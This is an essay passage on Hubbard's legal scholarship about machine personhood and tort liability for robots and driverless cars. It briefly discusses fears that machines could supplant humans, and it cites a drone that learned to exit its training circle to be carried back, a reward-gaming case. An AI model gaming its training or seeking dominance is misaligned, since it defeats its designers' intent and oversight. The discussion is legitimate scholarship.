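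Machines raise a further problem because their owners can copy them. Hubbard would identify a machine person by its memory, behavior and stable sense of self, not by its hardware. But he doesn't decide whether a copy would own the original's property, or whether a court could punish it for the original's crimes. He suggests that corporate law might help courts decide whether several linked computers are really one entity. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil," holding a person or company responsible for another company that is separate only on paper, and they might apply a similar idea to machines.

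### Reasons to refuse and reasons to accept

Hubbard first considers the reasons for denying personhood to a machine that passes the test, because he expects most people to react that way at first. One reason is that slaves are useful. He gives this no moral weight, and compares people who insist that no machine could ever be a person, whatever the evidence, to those who justified enslaving Africans by calling them inferior.

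A company might have a better argument for ownership, because Locke thought people were entitled to the products of their labor, and a company that has spent millions on a computer expects a return. Parents don't own the children they create and support, but they know from the start that they are raising persons. Hubbard's compromise, which resembles a scheme in Iain M. Banks's science fiction, is to let the machine repay the cost of producing it. The machine would be a debtor rather than a slave, and the company would absorb whatever the machine couldn't repay. If a machine cost $50 million and could realistically repay $10 million, the company would lose the other $40 million.

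Hubbard's main reason for accepting a machine as a person is equality, since being an artifact shouldn't matter if its abilities are equivalent to ours. He also gives practical reasons. A country with self-directed computers might do better economically than one without them, and a community in which people and machines both have rights and duties should be more stable. Machines that had no wish to dominate people might develop one if people tried to dominate them.

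### The fear of losing control

The objection to machine personhood that Hubbard took most seriously was that machines might replace humans as the dominant species. He thought people might have to compete with something like self-conscious machines within fifty years. Even kind machines could leave us living like the family dog, free to roam only within a large house and yard.

One response is to prevent anyone from building such machines. Hubbard didn't think this was clearly unjust, because it is hard to show that we have duties to beings that don't exist yet, but he doubted it would work. Technology usually advances in small, useful steps, so there may be no obvious point to stop, and someone will keep going. He gave the example of human cloning, which nine in ten Americans opposed in a 2001 poll. Congress still hadn't passed a law on reproductive cloning, and the United Nations had given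 up on a worldwide treaty. He also saw no way to program a computer that would keep it from becoming self-conscious, or keep it under control if it did. He warned that it might be too late by the time people agreed on the danger.

The other response is to build the machines but deny them rights. Hubbard thought that enslaving beings more capable than their masters might be impractical, and that exterminating them would in effect be genocide. He took his title from Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which androids sometimes kill their employers and escape to Earth. The novel's bounty hunter concludes that androids do dream of a better life without servitude. Hubbard asked why we should expect such beings to treat us peacefully if we refuse to accept them as persons.

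He therefore recommends recognizing self-ownership and looking for a way to live together. But he also says it might be prudent to deny or limit personhood for an artifact that could supplant us, even if it passes the test. This exception could exclude most of the machines that pass, because the machines most likely to pass may also be the ones people have most reason to fear.

A related problem with his hope for peace is that, as Rawls pointed out, a modus vivendi lasts only while the two sides' interests happen to converge. The University Computer System has a reason to bargain because it needs power and upkeep. A machine that could supply its own would have much less reason to keep the agreement, and Hubbard's test doesn't require it to care what happens to us.

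## Why did he think existing tort law could handle robots?

The androids article was about machines that Hubbard thought might exist within fifty years. For his next project, he turned to machines he expected within ten, which could hurt people without having minds if they were big and fast enough.

He took a first version to the We Robot conference in April 2012. In most sessions, a discussant presented the paper and then the author replied (University of Miami School of Law, *Video Archive of We Robot 2012*). Hubbard's discussant was Samir Chopra, a philosopher at Brooklyn College who had co-written a book on the law of artificial agents. Chopra (2012), in *We Robot 2012*, recalled asking Hubbard about "emergent behavior," meaning unpredictable behavior that a machine has in effect taught itself to reach a goal. He asked whether a machine's behavior could count as emergent only if the machine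 had properties of living systems, such as stability and the capacity to evolve. He also asked what the law should mean by autonomy, since Kant's definition would exclude some humans.

Chopra understood Hubbard to be claiming that emergent behavior would change tort doctrine. In the finished article, Hubbard argued nearly the opposite, that current doctrines can handle such behavior. He may have changed his mind in between, or the two positions may differ less than they seem to. The law professor Josh Blackman, who took notes on the session, wrote that plaintiffs might ask legislatures to ease their burden of proof. Hubbard raises that possibility in the article too, and predicts that these requests will mostly fail.

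The article appeared in the Florida Law Review in September 2014, though Hubbard's CV lists it under the Miami Law Review. The roboticist Jason O'Kane gave early advice on it. Hubbard also wrote a chapter on the subject for *Robot Law*, a collection published by Edward Elgar in 2016. The abstract of his April 2016 talk to computer scientists, Hubbard (2016), repeats the article's abstract almost word for word.

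### Robots outside the cage

Hubbard found no accepted definition of a robot, so he described robots by their size, mobility, connectivity, autonomy and intelligence. Connectivity is the ability to send and receive information. Autonomy means only that a machine responds to outside input by moving on its own. Intelligence is how fast it processes information and how much it learns from experience. This description is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner, an airplane's autopilot and perhaps a programmable thermostat. Hubbard was worried about sophisticated robots, which would be large, mobile and far more capable than these.

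Designers at the time made dangerous robots safe mainly by keeping them away from people or keeping a person in charge. A factory robot worked behind a barrier, or stopped when someone stepped into its danger zone. Nevada, the first state to regulate autonomous cars, required two people in any car being tested, one of them able to take over.

Hubbard thought this safety made robots much less useful. A robot that freezes whenever someone comes near can't help a nurse lift a patient, and a car that needs a driver is no use to a blind person. He compared robots with ordinary cars, which people keep using despite the deaths, pollution and urban sprawl because the benefits are so large. He expected society to relax its limits on robots too, and to accept some additional injuries in return for the benefits.

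### A driverless car hits a pedestrian

Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian crossing a dark street. To win damages from the maker, the pedestrian has to prove that a manufacturing, design or warning defect caused the injury.

A manufacturing defect might be a camera that the factory mounted two degrees off its specified angle, so that the car failed to detect a pedestrian. The maker and the dealer who sold the car are both strictly liable for the injury.

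If the car matches its specifications, the pedestrian can argue that the design is defective. This usually requires an expert witness to describe a reasonable alternative design. Say the maker sold 100,000 cars and could have added an infrared sensor to each for $400, or $40 million in all. If the sensors would have prevented $50 million in foreseeable injuries, including this one, leaving them out was a defect. If they would have prevented only $30 million, the pedestrian gets nothing from the maker.

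The maker can't escape liability just by showing that its cars are safer than human drivers. Hubbard thought such a defense would remove the incentive to make the cars safer still. Even if the pedestrian shows that a human would have braked in time, the pedestrian still has to show that the proposed alternative is safer on the whole, because a change that prevents one kind of accident may cause another.

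The car might also lack an adequate warning. If its sensors work badly in fog and many owners don't know it, the maker should tell them. A pedestrian hit in fog could sue over the missing warning if a warning would have kept the owner from using the car. Hubbard expected makers to owe more warnings after the sale, since they could send a message to every car at little cost. More warnings would still have a drawback, because owners who get too many stop reading them. He also thought courts might require makers to offer software updates, although under the law he described, a maker had no duty to recall a product unless the government ordered it to.

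Faulty code is harder to classify. A programming mistake departs from what the designers intended, as a crooked camera does, but it is present in every car. Hubbard preferred to treat it as a design defect, which spares the maker strict liability. The pedestrian's expert could offer the corrected program as the alternative design, but Hubbard would let the maker reply that no reasonable programmer would have found the mistake in as many as 100 million lines of code before the car went on sale. His rule makes sense if liability is meant to improve what companies do. It has the odd result, though, that the pedestrian can recover damages for a crooked camera even if no reasonable inspector would have noticed it, but not for a bug that no reasonable programmer would have noticed.

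### When nobody can prove what went wrong

Proof gets even harder when cars learn from experience and coordinate with one another. After two of them collide, it may be impossible to say what failed or why. Hubbard admitted that some of these problems might be "virtually insurmountable," but he answered that plaintiffs who can't prove a defect and causation lose, as they have for centuries. In the next chapter of *Robot Law*, however, Karnow (2016) speculated that applying the old tests to robots would change how those tests work.

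Hubbard also saw that victims with smaller losses could go uncompensated. Their lawyers work for a share of the winnings and pay the experts themselves, so they take cases that need expensive experts only when the damages are large. A pedestrian with a broken wrist and $40,000 in losses can sue a careless human driver fairly cheaply, because jurors know how people should drive. If the same case against a carmaker needs $100,000 worth of engineering testimony, no lawyer will take it. As cars do more of the driving, victims will bear more of these smaller losses themselves, even when the car was defective. Hubbard thought no-fault car insurance might help but doubted it would be easy to adopt.

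He was less worried about the makers. Liability would shift from drivers toward makers, which could raise the price of a car, but owners would save on insurance. Makers could buy insurance to make liability a predictable cost. He conceded that insurers might charge a lot or refuse coverage when a robot was too new to have a claims history.

### What earlier machines showed

Hubbard was confident in existing tort law largely because people had been suing over automatic machines for decades and companies had kept building them. These machines included elevators, escalators and a vending machine that served overheated soup. He looked more closely at three recent groups of cases.

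By the end of 2012 the world had between 1.2 and 1.5 million industrial robots. Injured workers usually couldn't sue their employers, because workers' compensation replaces that right with guaranteed benefits, so some sued the robots' makers. They generally lost, and Hubbard suggested this was partly because safe design is easy in a factory, where the maker can control the setting.

Cars had been turning into robots for years, with cruise control, antilock brakes and electronic stability control. Drivers sued over cruise control in particular. In 2010 South Carolina's supreme court threw out a verdict for the plaintiff in one such case, partly because the trial judge had let an unqualified expert testify. Toyota recalled 1.9 million cars over a software problem in 2014. The lawsuits and recall didn't seem to slow the carmakers, who kept adding automation and working on self-driving cars.

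The da Vinci surgical system was the most contested example. Surgeons control its instruments from a console, and its manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, didn't consider it a robot in the strict sense. The company faced about fifty product liability suits, settled at least one, and won a trial over whether it had trained a surgeon adequately. Regulators were examining the system, and some medical studies questioned whether it was worth its cost. Hubbard thought the law should work this way, with critics free to challenge a successful company that stayed in business.

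This evidence shows that lawsuits didn't stop these industries. It can't show how many useful machines companies abandoned for fear of being sued, since those left no record. It also doesn't show that the law treated victims fairly, since makers would have kept innovating even if the courts had been turning away people with good claims. And most of the machines in his sample were safe because they stood behind barriers or a person was in charge, and he expected those safeguards to disappear.

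### Employees, children and animals

Some scholars, including Chopra, had suggested extending existing doctrines to robots that act without human control. Hubbard thought this was possible but saw no urgent need for it. First, he expected ordinary negligence law to require more skill from users. The owner of a driverless car would have to recognize when it was malfunctioning, and someone who repaired it would have to work as well as a competent specialist.

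A court might treat a robot as an employee. Employers must pay for harm that employees negligently cause on the job, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. Hubbard thought the reasons for this rule depended on what human workers can do, so the rule would fit only a robot with nearly human abilities. Such a robot might pass his personhood test, and then a court would also have to ask whether anyone could own it. If nobody could, the robot itself should be liable.

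Comparing robots to children would change little, because parents are generally liable only for their own careless supervision. Animals are a closer match for a machine less intelligent than a person. Animal keepers also owe reasonable care in most cases, but they are strictly liable for wild animals and for pets they know to be unusually dangerous. Hubbard said nobody could tell which kind of animal a future robot would resemble.

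He gave a more definite answer about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, for which people are strictly liable. Testing an experimental driverless car might qualify, because it is risky and uncommon. The argument would weaken as such cars became common, so victims would have the most protection while the technology was new.

### The reforms he rejected

Many writers on the subject wanted larger changes. Hubbard divided them into those who worried about victims and those who worried about innovation, and thought each group ignored the other's concern.

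Kevin Funkhouser had proposed a no-fault fund for autonomous cars, modeled on the one for injuries from childhood vaccines. Carmakers would pay into it, and victims couldn't sue them. Hubbard refused to endorse the plan because it was unclear what the fund would cover. He asked whether it would pay if a car with no defect skidded on ice, or if a human driver ran into the car, and whether it would pay for pain and suffering.

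Jeffrey Gurney wanted makers to be strictly liable when fully autonomous cars caused accidents. Hubbard replied that most courts had already replaced the vague standard in section 402A with a cost test for design. He argued that paying for every accident could cripple the industry, and that paying for only some would require a rule for choosing them. Although he had defended a form of strict liability in 1978, he called Gurney's proposal "a giant step backward." If society wanted to spread the cost of accidents, he preferred no-fault insurance that pays drivers and passengers directly, because it costs less to run and nobody has to prove wrongdoing.

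The people worried about innovation wanted makers to face fewer lawsuits. Ryan Calo had proposed immunity for makers of "open" robots, which other people can program for their own purposes, and Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor had discussed it for autonomous vehicles. Hubbard replied that immunity for makers alone might not help them, because buyers would then face the cost of defects and would buy fewer robots. If buyers were immune too, injured people would be subsidizing a product that others profited from and enjoyed. He added that lawmakers who grant such broad immunity normally regulate the activity and give victims another source of compensation, but the robot proposals mostly did neither.

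Marchant and Lindor also considered federal preemption, under which national safety standards would block tort suits in state courts. Hubbard used two Supreme Court cases on car safety rules to show how unpredictable preemption could be. In 2000 the Court held that a federal airbag standard blocked a state claim, but in 2011 it held that a standard letting makers choose between types of rear seat belt did not block one. Congress could write a clearer rule, but Hubbard feared that carmakers would then dominate the agency that set the standards. They could afford to lobby it year after year, as the repeat players had done in his account of tort reform, while consumer groups were poor and loosely organized.

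Hubbard was right that several of these plans were not detailed enough to adopt. But he held the reformers to a higher standard than himself. He expected them to show in detail how they would balance safety and innovation, while he inferred from continued innovation that existing law already did so.

*Liability for Robots I* (2022) gives a stronger reason for wanting makers to move fast. It argues that machine error should harm society far less than human negligence does, so simply encouraging the switch to robots would probably prevent a great many accidents. If so, a year's delay caused by fear of lawsuits could injure more people than the lawsuits protect. Hubbard's objection to immunity still applies, because a maker that never pays for defects has less reason to fix them. But his answer depends on liability causing little delay, and his evidence for that came from machines that had already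 reached the market.

### Critics who wanted new rules

By 2019 many tort scholars had concluded that existing law wouldn't be enough. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, described a "tentative consensus" that robots would badly strain both negligence and design defect law. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin called for a new legal regime. Nora Freeman Engstrom thought a negligence system "designed for the Model T" would be a poor fit for automated accidents. David Vladeck suggested common enterprise liability, under which the companies behind a machine would share the cost when nobody could establish fault. Casey's introduction mentions Hubbard only in a list of scholars who had written on the subject, and the critics it quotes are not responding to him there.

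The critics' objection still applies to Hubbard's largest concession, that victims of a machine too complex to explain will lose their cases. They see this as a failure of the law, because the company chose to sell a machine that learns, and it profits from the machine and knows far more about it than the person injured.

In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Lemley and Casey give a strange example of such learning. Engineers were training a drone to fly toward the center of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that when it was far from the center, the quickest way there was to leave the circle. If a drone like that hit someone, it would be hard to say which decision by the engineers was careless. Lemley and Casey suggest that the law might focus less on moral guilt and more on no-fault liability, or at least define fault differently.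 Their suggestion was not a response to Hubbard.

Casey's own article contains the best reply on Hubbard's side. Under an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself," a jury may infer negligence from the accident, as it might if a barrel fell out of a warehouse window, so a plaintiff doesn't have to find the faulty line of code. Robots make such inferences easier because they constantly record what they sense. Hubbard had also noticed that a robotic car's memory would be useful evidence, but he didn't develop the point. Casey counted more than eighty reported accidents involving automated vehicles in California and found that conventional analysis had dealt with all of them.

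One of those accidents led to a new kind of claim. In December 2017 a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors company, began changing lanes in San Francisco, then moved back and knocked over a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued General Motors the next month, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. The company settled in 2018, so no court ruled on the theory.

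Nilsson's theory could solve a problem that Hubbard left open. A design claim requires engineers to compare the costs and benefits of a whole product line. If the claim is instead that a car drove carelessly, the jury judges one maneuver, as it would with a human driver. If courts accept such claims, the pedestrian with the broken wrist may be able to afford a lawsuit. Fault-based law would survive, as Hubbard expected, but victims of driverless cars wouldn't depend on the defect rules he thought would govern their cases. Some disputes would remain even with logs, because a record that a car swerved doesn't show whether swerving was the right decision.

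White and Baum (2017), in *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, reached a similar conclusion about the near term. They thought liability law could handle current and near-future robots but might struggle with advanced ones that deserved legal personhood. It might also struggle with advanced robots that threatened a global catastrophe, because a court can award damages only if someone survives.

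### Driverless cars arrive

In 2014 Hubbard predicted that driverless cars would probably be on the market within a decade. He was right about the timing, at least for taxis. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and by late 2026 its driverless cars were carrying passengers in several American cities. But Hubbard wrote mostly about privately owned cars, and worried about how liability would move from the owner to the maker. A robotaxi company runs and maintains the cars and may have designed the driving system, so an injured passenger or pedestrian has fewer parties to sue.

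American courts have so far mostly done what he expected. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, about a driver who had Autopilot on, reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it. The jury found the car's design and warnings defective and put a third of the blame on Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. These were ordinary product claims of the kind Hubbard had described for cars with human drivers. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and it offers little guidance on cars with no driver.

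Hubbard thought lawmakers would refuse to ease the burden of proof because it was too basic to tort law. That prediction has held up less well in Europe, which he wasn't writing about. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability, which member states must put into effect by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that a defect was likely, the court must presume the defect unless the maker rebuts it. A pedestrian injured in Europe could therefore win a case that Hubbard expected a pedestrian in the United States to lose.
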